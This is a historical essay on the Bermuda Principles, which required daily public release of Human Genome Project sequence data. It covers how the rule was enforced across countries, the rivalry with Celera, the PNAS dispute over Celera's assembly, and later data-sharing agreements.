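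Collins also made an argument about quality, telling the members that only the public project was fully committed to closing the gaps in the sequence. Olson, who had boycotted Bermuda, sharply criticised Celera's method on the same ground, and his testimony helped the project that had adopted the Bermuda rule. Maxson Jones and colleagues write of the public project that daily sharing "had come to its rescue". That may give daily sharing too much credit, since Collins and Olson also stressed quality and the Wellcome Trust committed extra money after Celera's announcement. But daily sharing was clearly one of the main arguments for the project, and the one that drew the sharpest contrast with a company.

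The contrast simplified the HGP's position on patents, and the two sides were closer on this point than they appeared at the hearing. Collins said that, to his knowledge, none of the genome centres were filing for intellectual property protection, and Patrinos said he was not aware of any filings by the public sequencers. Both were probably thinking of patents on raw sequence, since HGP laboratories did produce patents on genes they had studied. Venter told the committee that Celera would not seek patents on large sets of uncharacterised fragments.

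Celera's arrival also changed the reasons people gave for the rule. In February 1999, when the leading centres were debating whether to rush out a draft, Sulston argued for releasing unfinished sequence quickly because biologists found it useful and, "more importantly in the light of the Celera threat", because release prevented anyone from patenting the sequence itself. In worm research, usefulness had been almost the only reason given. Waterston later said that the agreement had clearly become more significant in 1998, and that "I'm not sure it would have had the impact it did without Celera".

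### How historians explain the principles

Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science, treats the principles as part of a longer change in who controlled genetic data. As Maxson Jones and colleagues summarise his account, the custom in small laboratories of keeping data until publication did not suit a project as large as the HGP. Funders and project leaders needed to monitor progress and quality, so from about 1990 they developed new rules about when laboratories had to hand over their data. The six-month rule of 1992 was an early one. The Bermuda Principles tightened it and redefined scientists' obligations to databases and journals.

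Maxson Jones and colleagues accept much of this but think it doesn't explain why the rule required daily release or how such a contentious rule was adopted. Hilgartner himself notes that its adoption surprised its strongest supporters. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the daily requirement to the worm laboratories. They attribute the rule's adoption to Sulston and Waterston's standing as the most productive sequencers in the world, and to the backing of the NIH and the Wellcome Trust. They stress that the HGP was at least as likely to copy human geneticists, who were a larger community with more restrictive habits.

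The two accounts are more compatible than this disagreement suggests. Hilgartner's explains why a project of this kind would adopt some rule on early release, and the worm history explains why that rule was daily release. Maxson Jones and colleagues have the stronger case on the choice of a day, because several other schedules were in use in 1996 and the two men who proposed daily release were already attempting it. Their evidence is biased, however, because they rely heavily on interviews from some 15 years after the event, and a good part of the story comes from Sulston and Waterston, whose side won. The transcript and Collins's notes provide a check, and they suggest that patents mattered more at the meeting than a history centred on the worm might imply.

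Neither account gives Celera any part in the origin of the rule. The familiar claim is still partly right, because competition with earlier companies helped bring about the meeting and made the public domain worth defending, and competition with Celera turned a loosely observed working practice into the HGP's best-known principle. The order of events also helped Collins in Congress. If the HGP had adopted daily release in June 1998, the rule would have looked like a tactic against a competitor. Because the rule was already two years old, he could present it as the standard of the field and Celera's quarterly schedule as a failure to meet it.

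## How the rule was enforced, evaded and amended

In June 1998 Collins told Congress that Celera's quarterly release schedule fell short of the field's 24-hour standard, but some centres in his own project had recently been no faster. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that technical problems kept some HGP centres to about one release a quarter in 1997, and similar difficulties continued into 1998. The Bermuda Principles were agreed by a show of hands and were not legally binding, but the centres do seem to have refrained from patenting raw sequence. The German and Japanese governments also eventually let their human sequencing laboratories follow the principles instead of conflicting national policies.

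### Grants and patents

The Wellcome Trust and the NIH made rapid release a condition of their human sequencing grants in 1996. Because they funded most human sequencing, few large centres could refuse the condition. Despite Olson's objections, his laboratory, which had one of the NIH's pilot grants, had put all its finished human sequence in the public databases by February 1998. The pilot grants ran for two years, with a third year that depended on performance.

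The Department of Energy was a founder of the HGP but had limited say over nightly release. Patrinos was sceptical of the practice, but he recalls that if his agency had protested, the NIH "could have very easily ignored us". The department never issued a formal policy, though by 1997 it was pressing its investigators to follow the strictest reading of the principles. In 1998, both US agencies were satisfied if a centre posted assemblies over 2 kb on its website within 24 hours, according to the official report of the third Bermuda meeting, which NHGRI (2012) released under a freedom-of-information request. The figure that Collins gave Congress was therefore the agencies' working standard by then. China's funders had to accept daily release before their scientists could join the HGP in 1999.

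Patents were harder to control. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities, nonprofits and small businesses the first right to patent inventions they make with federal money. Congress wanted more commercial products from the research it funded. A grant condition that banned patents would have taken that legal right away from grantees. Elke Jordan, deputy director of the NIH genome centre, told *Science* in 1996 that neither US agency could "legally restrict researchers or their institutions from applying for patents".

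The NIH could have tried to get around the Act by filing a Determination of Exceptional Circumstances, a formal finding that the usual rule should not apply, but it never did. In its April 1996 policy, the NIH instead acknowledged the grantees' rights, called raw sequence an inappropriate subject for patents, and warned that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence. So the NIH could dictate when its grantees released data but only discourage them from seeking patents.

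Grantees appear to have complied, perhaps partly because raw sequence was poorly suited to patenting. David Cox, who led Stanford's part in the HGP and later worked at Pfizer, joked that burning the money would be more fun than spending it to patent sequence nobody understood.

### Promises, reservations and checks

The HGP's leaders also relied on embarrassment. Centres brought figures for what they had finished to the later Bermuda meetings, where everyone could compare them with the centres' predictions from the year before. Branscomb called the peer pressure the principles made possible "punishment by public humiliation".

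The table covers nine of the 13 centres for the year to February 1998, with figures in millions of letters from the report that NHGRI released. The last column gives the share of each centre's finished human sequence, including work from earlier years, that was in the public databases by then.

| Centre | Predicted | Finished | Share of prediction | Share in databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington University (Waterston) | 24 | 19.7 | 82% | 92% |
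| University of Tokyo | 3.4 | 2.4 | 71% | 57% |
| Jena | 6 | 3.8 | 63% | 100% |
| Sanger Centre (Sulston) | 35 | 21.4 | 61% | 97% |
| University of Washington (Olson) | 6 | 3.1 | 51% | 100% |
| Whitehead Institute (Lander) | 20 | 6.9 | 35% | 94% |
| TIGR | 11 | 3.7 | 34% | 100% |
| Department of Energy institute | 20 | 4.7 | 24% | 74% |
| Stanford University | 5 | 0.35 | 7% | 78% |
| All 13 centres | 156.4 | 75.2 | 48% | 93% |

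Every centre missed its prediction, and together they missed by more than half. Two also had to correct the totals they had reported a year earlier. The Whitehead Institute cut its figure from 2.1 million letters to 0.08 million because the sequence had still been in progress, and the Department of Energy's institute cut its figure from 4 million to just under 1 million. The comparison exposed exaggeration but doesn't seem to have deterred it much, since most centres told the 1998 meeting that their next, much larger increases were feasible.

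The centres did better on release than on production, with 93% of finished sequence in the databases. Two laboratories whose leaders had attacked the principles, Olson's and TIGR, had deposited everything, while Sulston's and Waterston's had small backlogs. These figures cover only finished sequence, so they don't show how quickly centres posted unfinished assemblies. Finished sequence was also hard to count. Three ways of searching GenBank gave totals of about 100, 60 and 100 million letters, so the delegates wanted each centre to keep a list of its submissions.

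The public index of planned sequencing gave centres a more practical reason to release data. The 1997 limit let a centre reserve about three times what it had released the previous year. Based on the output in the table, the Sanger Centre could have reserved roughly 64 million letters and Stanford about 1 million, barely enough for the smallest region the rules allowed. A slow laboratory therefore could not keep others away from a large, medically interesting region for years. The index also helped centres to police one another. Hattori recalls that his Tokyo group was criticised for starting on chromosome 21 without declaring it first.

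By 1998 several delegates thought the limit was too tight, because production was growing too quickly for the previous year's output to be a good guide and mapping had to start well before sequencing. The Sanger Centre wanted to register an interest in the whole of chromosome 1, and said that this meant accepting responsibility for finishing it. Others worried that larger claims would reduce the pressure to produce sequence without gaps. The delegates agreed to list mapping and sequencing plans separately and to treat entries as expressions of interest instead of exclusive claims. They would review at future meetings whether centres had delivered. Peer judgement thus replaced a limit that anyone could calculate, a change that probably suited the largest centres.

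Competing on output rewards speed, so the HGP also needed a check on accuracy. The 1997 delegates endorsed an exchange of raw data for this purpose. As the U.S. Department of Energy describes it, another centre would reassemble the readings behind a finished sequence and compare the result with the database entry. It would then settle any discrepancies by consultation or by sequencing the DNA again. Each dataset would go to two centres, in the hope that they would compete to find errors.

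NHGRI's centres had completed two large rounds of quality checks by February 1998. Most of the clones they checked (pieces of DNA copied by bacteria) met the agreed accuracy standard, and groups that fell short re-analysed their sequence. Several of the errors in the second round came from unstable clones. All the delegates agreed to join an international round, which was due to finish in time for NHGRI's review of that October's grant applications, so a centre with sloppy data would have risked its funding as well as its reputation.

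### Germany, Japan and France

Because of differences in patent law, the Americans were asking foreign colleagues to give up patent opportunities that American laboratories could keep under the principles. Many other countries had no equivalent of the American grace period, so a German laboratory that posted a gene overnight could lose any chance of patenting it, even if it later worked out what the gene did. HUGO asked these countries to adopt a grace period, without success.

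Germany's research ministry had brought eight companies into its genome programme after critics complained that industry was not contributing. In return for seeing new data before its public release, the companies paid for a patenting and licensing agency. The ministry thought the delay was in line with normal practice in the field, which had been true before the first Bermuda meeting. At the second meeting, in 1997, delegates objected "in the strongest possible terms". They feared that privileged access in one country would undermine early release in others and cause centres to sequence the same regions twice. One delegate proposed lobbying to put the matter on the agenda of the next G7 summit.

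On 21 March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to Frank Laplace, who ran the German programme at the ministry. They restated that nobody should have prior exclusive access to human sequence, and warned that if the restrictions continued, the German programme would by definition not be participating in the HGP (NHGRI, 1997). The ministry also faced pressure at home from André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium and had trained in Sulston's laboratory. He threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million (about $12 million) unless he could publish his data immediately.

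The ministry informally suspended the companies' access that month. In May it held a meeting in Bonn and invited the leading American and British figures, but none came. By the 1998 Bermuda meeting it had formally exempted the sequencing consortium, and the delegates applauded the news. The companies kept their privilege over the rest of the German programme until 2004. The ministry later said it had acted mainly to keep German scientists as equal members of the field. It could not trace any patent to the policy, so it may have given up little.

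The threat of exclusion meant that German scientists could lose their accepted role in the most prestigious project in biology. They would still have had access to the sequence, because anyone could download it, as anyone could download model weights once a developer had posted them. The threat was credible because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could have sequenced the whole genome without partners. Morgan said that if laboratories "didn't play ball", the big centres "would just roll over them".

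In Japan, the science agency's check on finished sequence delayed its release. After the 1998 meeting, Collins, Patrinos and Morgan (1998) sent a warning letter to Ken-ichi Matsubara of Osaka University, a senior figure in Japanese genomics who did not run a sequencing centre. They complained that only Yoshiyuki Sakaki's group was releasing unfinished data rapidly, that three other centres apparently were not, and that the agency held finished sequence for an "undefined period". The last point was unfair, since the report of the Bermuda meeting put the agency's delay at about three months. That delay probably explains why the University of Tokyo had the lowest share of finished sequence in the databases of any centre. Some delegates also suspected the agency of using the time to look for patents.

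The letter hinted that international cooperation could suffer but did not explicitly threaten exclusion. That October, Sakaki took charge of a new Japanese programme that followed the Bermuda Principles, while two other teams finished their existing grants under the old rules. The agency never adopted a written policy, and Sakaki called the arrangement a "non-written agreement".

France avoided a warning letter by treating in-house and joint projects differently. Genoscope, the national sequencing centre, released data immediately from its in-house projects, which included human chromosomes 3 and 14. For joint projects with other French laboratories, the research ministry decided case by case. Jean Weissenbach, Genoscope's director, said that his centre, unlike the Sanger Centre, was not strong enough to impose its rules on collaborators. None of the joint projects involved human DNA at the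 time, so the exception did little harm to the HGP, but delegates worried about later projects. They offered to help change the policy, as they had in Germany.

In all three countries, leading sequencers wanted to follow the principles and their funders let them, but none of the funders dropped its wider plans to commercialise genome research. Patrinos, who signed both warning letters, later said the principles had sounded "like a declaration of war" to groups whose governments had different ideas.

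### What counted as compliance

At the 1998 meeting, most American, British and German centres reported that they were "achieving or aspiring to" immediate release. That wording overstated compliance, since only a few of the NIH's own grantees could manage daily release. The HGP's leaders tolerated considerable delays. Their formal warnings went to Germany, where companies saw data first, and to Japan, where the reason for the delay was unclear. They seem to have cared less about how long a delay lasted than about who might be gaining from it.

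In practice, a centre complied if it released data well before publication, gave nobody private access and left raw sequence unpatented. Compliance in this sense was high, but compliance with the daily target was poor until at least 1998. Release also did not guarantee that people could use the data. Rosenthal's group in Jena visited every centre's website as an outside user would, and recommended that centres link sequence to the matching maps and let visitors search it.

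Enforcement became easier after Celera appeared. In 1999 the HGP concentrated its sequencing in five large centres, all funded by the NIH, the Department of Energy or the Wellcome Trust, and their leaders often held weekly phone calls. The HGP's later record is therefore weaker evidence that a large and varied group would have kept to the rule.

### Credit and first publication

Biologists build careers on papers, but a centre that releases its data daily allows anyone else to write the first analysis. Outsiders may even have an advantage, because they can analyse the data while the centre is producing more. Grant conditions could not solve this problem for the sequencers. The centres were already struggling to recruit staff in 1998. Biotechnology companies paid better, and delegates accepted that a career in sequencing was unlikely to lead to academic promotion. The University of Washington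 group said the only solution it had found was to leave the university system and form a company.

NHGRI's 2000 policy reserved the first broad analysis of a dataset for its producers, but the dispute continued. At a 2001 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, researchers argued over whether scientists could claim authorship rights for work they had not yet done. Celera had also used the HGP's data in its own assembly, and Lander pressed for a discussion of fair use.

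In January 2003 about 40 data producers, users, database managers and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. According to the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), they recommended extending the Bermuda Principles to all sequence data, including raw readings and assemblies made by Celera's method. They also wanted rapid release from other "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to produce data or materials for other scientists. Laboratories testing their own hypotheses could decide for themselves whether to release data rapidly.

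The delegates admitted that guaranteeing producers the first publication would require restrictions that would defeat the point of open release. Instead, they divided responsibility among funders, producers and users, and NHGRI proposed to write this division into its policy. In May 2009, Genome Canada and other funders convened a larger workshop in Toronto, which produced a more detailed version.

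| Party | Fort Lauderdale, 2003 | Toronto, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Require free release as a condition of funding; support producers in analysing their own data | Announce release requirements with the funding call; have reviewers assess data-sharing plans |
| Producers | Release data immediately; publish a description of the project, if feasible at the start | State planned analyses in a citable document; limit any protected period to global analyses and ideally to a year |
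| Users | Cite the source; respect the producers' interest in publishing on their data | Publish freely on other questions; talk to the producers if the work overlaps with their plans |
| Journals | Use peer review to keep the system fair | Remind reviewers to check the conditions on data |

The Fort Lauderdale text is weak because it asks users to respect the producers' interests but rules out any restriction on use. It also tells producers to accept occasional breaches of etiquette as a necessary risk. Users who ignored the request faced no set penalty. Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019) attributes years of debate to the lack of defined policies on use, including debate over whether producers had a tacit right to publish first.

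The Toronto statement was clearer because it limited the scope and duration of the producers' priority. Someone studying a single gene could publish at once, while someone planning a survey of the whole dataset might be expected to wait up to a year. The statement still relied on reviewers and editors to notice violations. Workshop participants reported that outsiders' papers had rarely affected what producers published later. If so, scientists may have feared being beaten to a paper more often than it happened, but the claim was based on participants' experiences rather than a systematic count.

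### Sharing since the genome project

The Toronto participants also found that many scientists outside the major sequencing centres did not know the details of the earlier agreements. Gitter (2011), a legal scholar, similarly writes that open access was the norm for large, publicly funded databases, but that many smaller projects that also produced vast amounts of data did not share it. Funders' rules were still inconsistent in 2019, when *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* reported that some required immediate release while others let researchers keep data private until their first publication.

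*The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell 2021) gives the harshest assessment. By then laboratories had produced genetic readouts for tens of millions of people. Journal and funder rules should have let anyone use the data behind published studies, but Powell describes scientists as struggling to keep the information free. The criticism is probably fair for published data, which researchers had agreed to share. But the comparison with the HGP makes the past look better than it was, because Powell describes the Bermuda Principles as allowing no delays or exceptions, when the HGP had many of both.

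Scientists are depositing more sequence than they used to. The Sanger Institute (2024) reports that the number of assembled sequences in one public repository grew about sevenfold in a decade, from 651.5 million. One project on the bacteria that cause pneumonia, which uses and contributes such data, has more than 50 international partners. But sequencing has also become far cheaper, so the repository could have grown this much even if scientists were sharing a smaller proportion of their data. Rapid release seems to have lasted best in projects that funders set up as shared resources. It is harder for the genomes of identifiable people, because privacy often rules out putting them in the public domain.

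## How open data affected the rival company

Celera could download for free whatever the HGP posted and add it to its own data, which left the company with less work to do on those regions. But once a region was public, nobody could newly patent its bare sequence, and customers had less reason to pay Celera for it. Whether daily release hurt Celera on balance depends on which effect was larger, and that probably changed as the public sequence became more complete.

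### Patents on what the HGP had posted

A posted contig was prior art, so a company that later sequenced the same region had nothing to patent unless it knew what the gene did. A company that did know could still claim something the posting lacked, such as a test for a harmful mutation or a drug that acts on the gene's protein.

A company could also take a shortcut to a patent by comparing a new gene with known ones by computer and guessing its function from the resemblance. Sulston (2002), in *Playing Politics*, a chapter of his memoir, says that the HGP tried to pre-empt such "trivial patenting" by publishing the comparisons itself. The Sanger Centre and the European Bioinformatics Institute wrote a program called Ensembl, which automatically marked likely genes in the public sequence and went online in October 1999.

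The date of posting mattered more outside the United States. Suppose a company sequenced a gene in January, the HGP posted the same gene's sequence in March, and the company worked out the gene's function in November. Under the American rules of the time, the company could usually still apply for a patent in November, because it had a year from the posting to file and could show that it had the sequence first. Europe had no such grace period, so the March posting prevented the company from claiming the sequence, even though its own work was earlier. It could still claim a new use for the gene.

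A company could protect its patent claims from the HGP's data releases by filing early. The 6,500 provisional applications that Celera announced in October 1999 probably served this purpose, since data the HGP posted after an application was filed could not be used against it. But in June 2000 Venter told a British television interviewer that the patents Celera might license to its drug-company partners would number in the "small double digit figures". Sulston thought the HGP's releases had changed the company's business plan, "or at least the spin" it put on its activities. That is plausible, but Venter's figure covered only patents that might be licensed to partners, and he also mentioned that the US patent office had just raised its standards, which could help explain the low number.

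The biotechnology industry's trade association played down the loss. Its spokesman said in March 2000 that no patent would ever be granted on raw genome sequence (BIO 2000). If so, Celera lost few potential US patents to daily release, and the larger threat was to its database.

### What customers no longer had to buy

Celera's database combined its own sequence with the HGP's. Sulston (2002) points out in *In the Open* that a private database of this kind always holds more than the public one until the public sequence is finished. Subscribers were paying for the extra data and for Celera's software, and every HGP release reduced the amount of extra data.

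Some of Celera's likely customers also paid to make data public. When Celera launched in 1998, it planned to sell, as one of its main products, a catalogue of SNPs, which are single-letter differences between people's DNA. Drug companies wanted this information to predict who would respond to a medicine. Other companies announced their own SNP databases, and Glaxo Wellcome then began asking other large drug companies whether they could build one together.

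In April 1999 ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust launched the SNP Consortium, with $3 million from each company and $14 million from the trust. It commissioned three Human Genome Project centres to find 300,000 SNPs by 2001 and put them in a free public database. As competitors, the companies might have broken American antitrust law by pooling their research privately, but they could describe a free database as "pre-competitive". Merck had paid for public gene fragments in 1995 for similar reasons. In both cases, drug companies expected to make their money from medicines, so they gained if the underlying data became cheap.

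### What Celera got for free

In January 2000 Celera announced that it had sequenced 81% of the genome and that, together with the public data, it had 90%. To many journalists this sounded as if Celera had done nine times as much as the HGP. Sulston explains where the numbers came from. Celera had read enough fragments to cover the genome an average of 1.75 times. Because the fragments fall at random, some places get several reads and others get none. By a standard approximation, the unread share is e^−c for an average coverage of c. That is about 17% here, close to the 19% Celera had not sequenced. The HGP had about half the genome in draft, so it could be expected to fill about half of that 19%, bringing the total to 90%. The HGP's half was also in much better order, since its centres had covered each piece about four times and knew where it belonged.

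Celera also said it would stop at fourfold coverage instead of the planned tenfold. It ended up with 5.1-fold, about half the sequencing it had planned. *Nature*'s news team inferred that the company would now have to fit its data to the HGP's framework. The company called this a "de facto collaboration". Sulston told the BBC it was "a sort of con-job".

The HGP could have tried to stop Celera from restricting the public data. Tim Hubbard, who led sequence analysis at the Sanger Centre, proposed a licence modelled on those used for free software. Anyone could have used the data, developed products from it and redistributed it, but nobody could have added restrictions when passing it on. Celera would have been able to use the data only in a product that its customers were free to share. The Wellcome Trust's head of legal matters drafted an agreement.

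Staff at the public databases strongly opposed the proposed licence. They had spent decades establishing that deposited data came without conditions, and companies such as Incyte had long sold databases containing public data without anyone objecting. They also warned that foreign partners who had fought their own governments over the Bermuda Principles would feel betrayed, and that Celera would portray the licence as sabotage. The HGP's leaders dropped the proposal. Sulston had been drawn to it but later agreed with the critics, because unrestricted access was the project's "biggest selling point". The HGP deliberately chose to keep supplying a competitor, which makes sense if its political support depended on being clearly more open than Celera.

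### The dispute in PNAS

After both sides published in February 2001, a technical dispute began over how much the public data had helped Celera. Celera presented its paper as a success for the whole-genome shotgun method, in which a computer reassembles the entire genome from random fragments. Three HGP leaders, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, challenged this in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in March 2002. They noted that Celera had never published an assembly of its own data alone. Both of its published assemblies also used the HGP's data.

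By their count, the combined data covered the genome 12.6 times, and the HGP supplied 7.5 of that, or about 60%. Celera had also used the HGP's maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes. Celera counted a smaller HGP share, 2.9-fold out of 8, because it had used a computer to cut the HGP's contigs into artificial reads of 550 letters instead of using the HGP's original reads.

The HGP leaders objected mainly to how Celera made these cuts. Real reads fall at random and leave gaps, but the artificial reads were evenly spaced and each overlapped the next by half its length, so a computer could easily rejoin them. Celera said the cuts were meant to break up any mistakes in the contigs. Waterston and colleagues accepted that aim as reasonable but argued that the even spacing kept nearly all of the HGP's assembly intact. They tested this on chromosome 22, whose finished sequence was already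 public.

Celera's Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied in the next issue with *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They objected that Celera had cut up 677,708 contigs, most of them only 6,000 to 8,000 letters long, and not the HGP's finished assembly. They also said a test on one finished chromosome was too easy. The whole genome has about 100 times as many copies of each repeated sequence, and draft data contains errors, so the computer has to accept overlaps that don't match exactly. They ran the test again under harder conditions. The last column below is a standard measure of how well an assembly holds together, and higher is better.

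| Test by | Reads given to the computer | Half the sequence is in contigs of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random, twofold | About 2,000 letters |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random, fivefold | 11,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced, twofold | 421,000 |
| Myers and colleagues | The same, with overlaps that may differ by 6% | 256,000 |
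| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22 within all the HGP's data | 20,400 |
| Myers and colleagues | All the HGP's data | 6,800 |

Celera's second argument was based on its paired reads. It had read both ends of each DNA fragment, producing 27 million reads in pairs a known distance apart. If one read of a pair lies in one contig and its partner lies in another, the pair shows that the two contigs are neighbours. Myers and colleagues said that these pairs had determined the order of the genome over millions of letters. Half of Celera's sequence was in ordered groups of contigs over 3.56 million letters long, compared with 0.27 million for the HGP's. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of Celera's assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method.

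PNAS also ran a commentary by Phil Green of the University of Washington. According to Sulston, Green agreed with the HGP's leaders and went further, questioning whether the whole-genome method was as fast and efficient as its supporters claimed. Green then told *The Scientist* that Celera was backpedalling on its 2001 claims (Maher, *Public Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*). He had stayed out of the HGP consortium to remain independent, but he had published a detailed case against the whole-genome method in 1997. The two sides argued the point again in PNAS in 2003.

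The two sides were partly describing different steps, and the last row of the table gives each some support. Cutting up the contigs and reassembling them gave about three pieces for each original, so much of the HGP's assembly was lost, but pieces thousands of letters long survived. Celera therefore probably got much of its short-range continuity from the HGP, its long-range order from its own paired reads, and its positions on the chromosomes from the HGP's maps.

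The HGP's public data probably saved Celera time and money on a draft that it could eventually have produced in some form without them. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, describes an assembly that Celera made in December 2001 from its own reads and 104,000 publicly available read pairs. It contained 92.7% of the HGP's nearly complete sequence of 2003, and 97% of it was in the right order and orientation. In *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004), Venter said he hoped it would end "all this whining". The assembly undercuts Sulston's suggestion that there would have been no draft at all without the public project. But Celera made it ten months after the 2001 papers, with improved software, and it still had over 200,000 gaps.

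The dispute put the HGP's leaders in an odd position, because the more Celera had depended on their data, the more their own release policy had helped a competitor. They accepted this and ended their paper by citing Celera's quick publication as evidence for the value of open data.

### Weighing the two effects

In an example with invented figures, a company's exclusive data is worth 500 and costs 300 to sequence, for a profit of 200. A public project then releases half of the same data, which reduces the exclusive value to 250. The release also saves the company 60 on sequencing, so its costs fall to 240 and its profit falls to 10.

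More generally, if the public project releases a share r of the data and the company saves a fixed amount s, then:

profit = 500 × (1 − r) − (300 − s)

With s fixed at 60, release hurts the company only if 500 × r is more than 60, or r is above 12%. Below 12%, the free data is worth more to the company than the exclusivity it loses. If r is above 52%, the company makes a loss.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the saving grows in proportion to the release, reaching 60 when half the data is public, release hurts the company from the start, because each 1% released costs it 5 and saves it 1.2. If customers would pay 200 of the 500 for software and service however much data was public, the threshold beyond which release hurts the company rises from 12% to 20%, and releasing half the data leaves a profit of 110. Venter was counting on this second case when he compared Celera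 with Bloomberg.

Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for Celera, but its negotiating position is a clue. On 29 December 1999 the two sides met to discuss merging their data. Celera's team wanted the HGP to stop producing and releasing data once the combined coverage was deep enough for a complete draft. Tony White, who ran Celera's parent company, also wanted to bar others from using the merged data commercially for three to five years. Collins would consider a year at most. A company that expected to gain from more free data would be unlikely to ask the HGP to stop, so Celera's managers seem to have thought they were past the break-even point, or soon would be.

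### A faster public project

Releasing data hurts a competitor more if the public project produces it quickly, and Celera's arrival made the HGP change how it worked. In September 1998 the project's leaders moved the target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003. In February 1999 the five main centres met in Houston and agreed to produce a rough draft of the whole genome first, within little more than a year. Before the meeting, Waterston had doubted this was feasible, while Sulston had sided with Collins. About 15% of the sequence was finished, and Waterston thought the existing plan could bring that to half by the end of 2000.

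The NIH then gave $81.6 million over ten months to three centres: the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. The other two main centres were the Sanger Centre and the Department of Energy's institute. Five smaller American centres from the pilot programme got nothing in that round. Foreign partners learned of the new timetable from the announcement, and they could keep their regions only if they kept pace. Rosenthal, who had risked his career to get Germany to accept the Bermuda Principles, said the announcement gave the impression that his group was "not needed".

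The centres also needed the new sequencing machines that Celera was using, which Celera's parent company made and sold for $300,000 each. The Whitehead Institute ordered 125. White later told *Forbes* that launching Celera had "set off an arms race" in which everyone had to buy his company's equipment. The machine business reported sales of over $1 billion in the year after the launch. So even if the HGP's data ruined Celera's database, the parent company earned money from the machines that produced the data.

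Many commentators said the race had speeded up the HGP, and some put the gain at as much as ten years. A *New York Times* report, summarised in California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, called the competition "enormously beneficial overall". Sulston accepts that Celera caused the formal draft of 2000 but thinks the company made little or no difference to the finishing date. The Sanger Centre had funding from 1996 to finish a sixth of the genome by 2002, and it did so by May 2001 despite the disruption caused by the draft. He argues that the other large centres would not have let Sanger get ahead.

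Some evidence supports this. Sulston (2002) recalls in *Megalomania* that in December 1994 he was already urging the Wellcome Trust to cover most of the genome by 2001. The Sanger Centre's request to raise its share from a sixth to a third was also under way before Celera appeared, although the trust did not approve it until days afterwards. If the centres had continued at the pace Waterston described in Houston, they would have finished around mid-2003, close to the actual date.

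But that pace already reflected plans made after Celera's launch. Funders had turned down the most ambitious proposals of 1994, and nobody can know whether Congress and the Wellcome Trust would have paid for a faster project without a competitor. The race could also have delayed the finished sequence. Olson feared that announcing a draft would demoralize the people who had to complete the work. Celera fairly clearly brought the draft forward, but its effect on the finished sequence could have been anything from a small delay to a gain of a few years.

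### The Clinton–Blair statement

On 14 March 2000 President Bill Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw data on the human genome (The White House, *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair*, 2000). They praised the HGP's release policy and encouraged other scientists to adopt it. They also said that intellectual property protection for "gene-based inventions" would be important for new medicines. The statement had no legal force. The Wellcome Trust's director had been lobbying for it for over a year.

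After an early White House briefing, CBS Radio News told its listeners that the two leaders had agreed to stop people from patenting individual genes. CNNfn's *Genomics shares slammed amid concerns over access to genetic data* (2000) reported that the Nasdaq biotechnology index fell more than 12% that day. Lewis reported in *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data* that Celera's shares fell 19% and Incyte's 27%. Sulston puts the loss at $30 billion for ten companies alone. Collins and Clinton's science adviser had to correct the story at a lunchtime press briefing.

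Bioprocess Online (2000) reported that Celera quickly announced that its policy fully agreed with the statement. The index regained 3% the next day, and Seachrist reported in *BioWorld* that genomics companies were calling the release of public data a major plus for their business. The claim was partly true, since free data cut their costs, but the companies also had a reason to reassure investors.

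The fall in Celera's share price is poor evidence of how much open data harmed the company. The HGP had been releasing data for years, so the Clinton–Blair statement told investors almost nothing new about what would be public. Many were reacting to a patent ban that the statement did not contain. Share prices were also extremely high before the fall, and Celera's had risen from about $40 in the autumn of 1999 to $258 in January. About two weeks before the statement, its parent company sold 3.8 million Celera shares at $225 each. Celera therefore had roughly $855 million from the sale before the price fell, far more than the $300 million that had launched the company.

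### The end of the data business

Celera produced a draft of the human genome, published a paper in *Science* and attracted paying subscribers, but its human data lost their exclusivity as the HGP closed the remaining gaps. The company tried to stay ahead by sequencing the mouse genome. In July 2001 it announced a mouse draft with fivefold coverage. A public–private consortium that released its data freely had recently reached threefold coverage. Some laboratories paid for access to Celera's data but said they looked forward to the free finished version. Venter called for an end to public funding of mouse sequencing, as he had for the human genome, but neither effort succeeded.

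Venter left Celera in January 2002 as it turned towards developing drugs. By early 2004 Celera's scientists had put all three of their human assemblies in GenBank, partly "to preserve the historical record". The company ended its database subscriptions in 2005 and gave the remaining data to the public.

Open data was probably the main reason Celera's human genome database could not last, because few customers will keep paying for a sequence they can download free. The company also faced other pressures, as investors had lost enthusiasm for genomics after 2000 and drug development promised larger profits than selling information. The HGP's policy took several years to have this effect, and in the meantime it helped Celera produce a draft with half the sequencing it had planned.

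## How open data affected later research and products

For one to two years after Celera published its draft in February 2001, about 6% of human genes were available only on the company's terms. The HGP then sequenced those genes and put them in the public domain. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams used this interval to estimate that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development involving those genes by 20 to 30%.

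### Celera's terms and prices

Users could get the draft free, through Celera's website or on a DVD, if they promised not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Academics could publish what they found. They could download up to a million letters a week, according to a news item from the time, *Dispute over human genome data*, and at that rate the whole genome would have taken nearly 58 years. University researchers who wanted the full set on disc needed a senior official to co-sign the request, according to California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online*. *Science* kept its own copy in escrow in case Celera broke the agreement.

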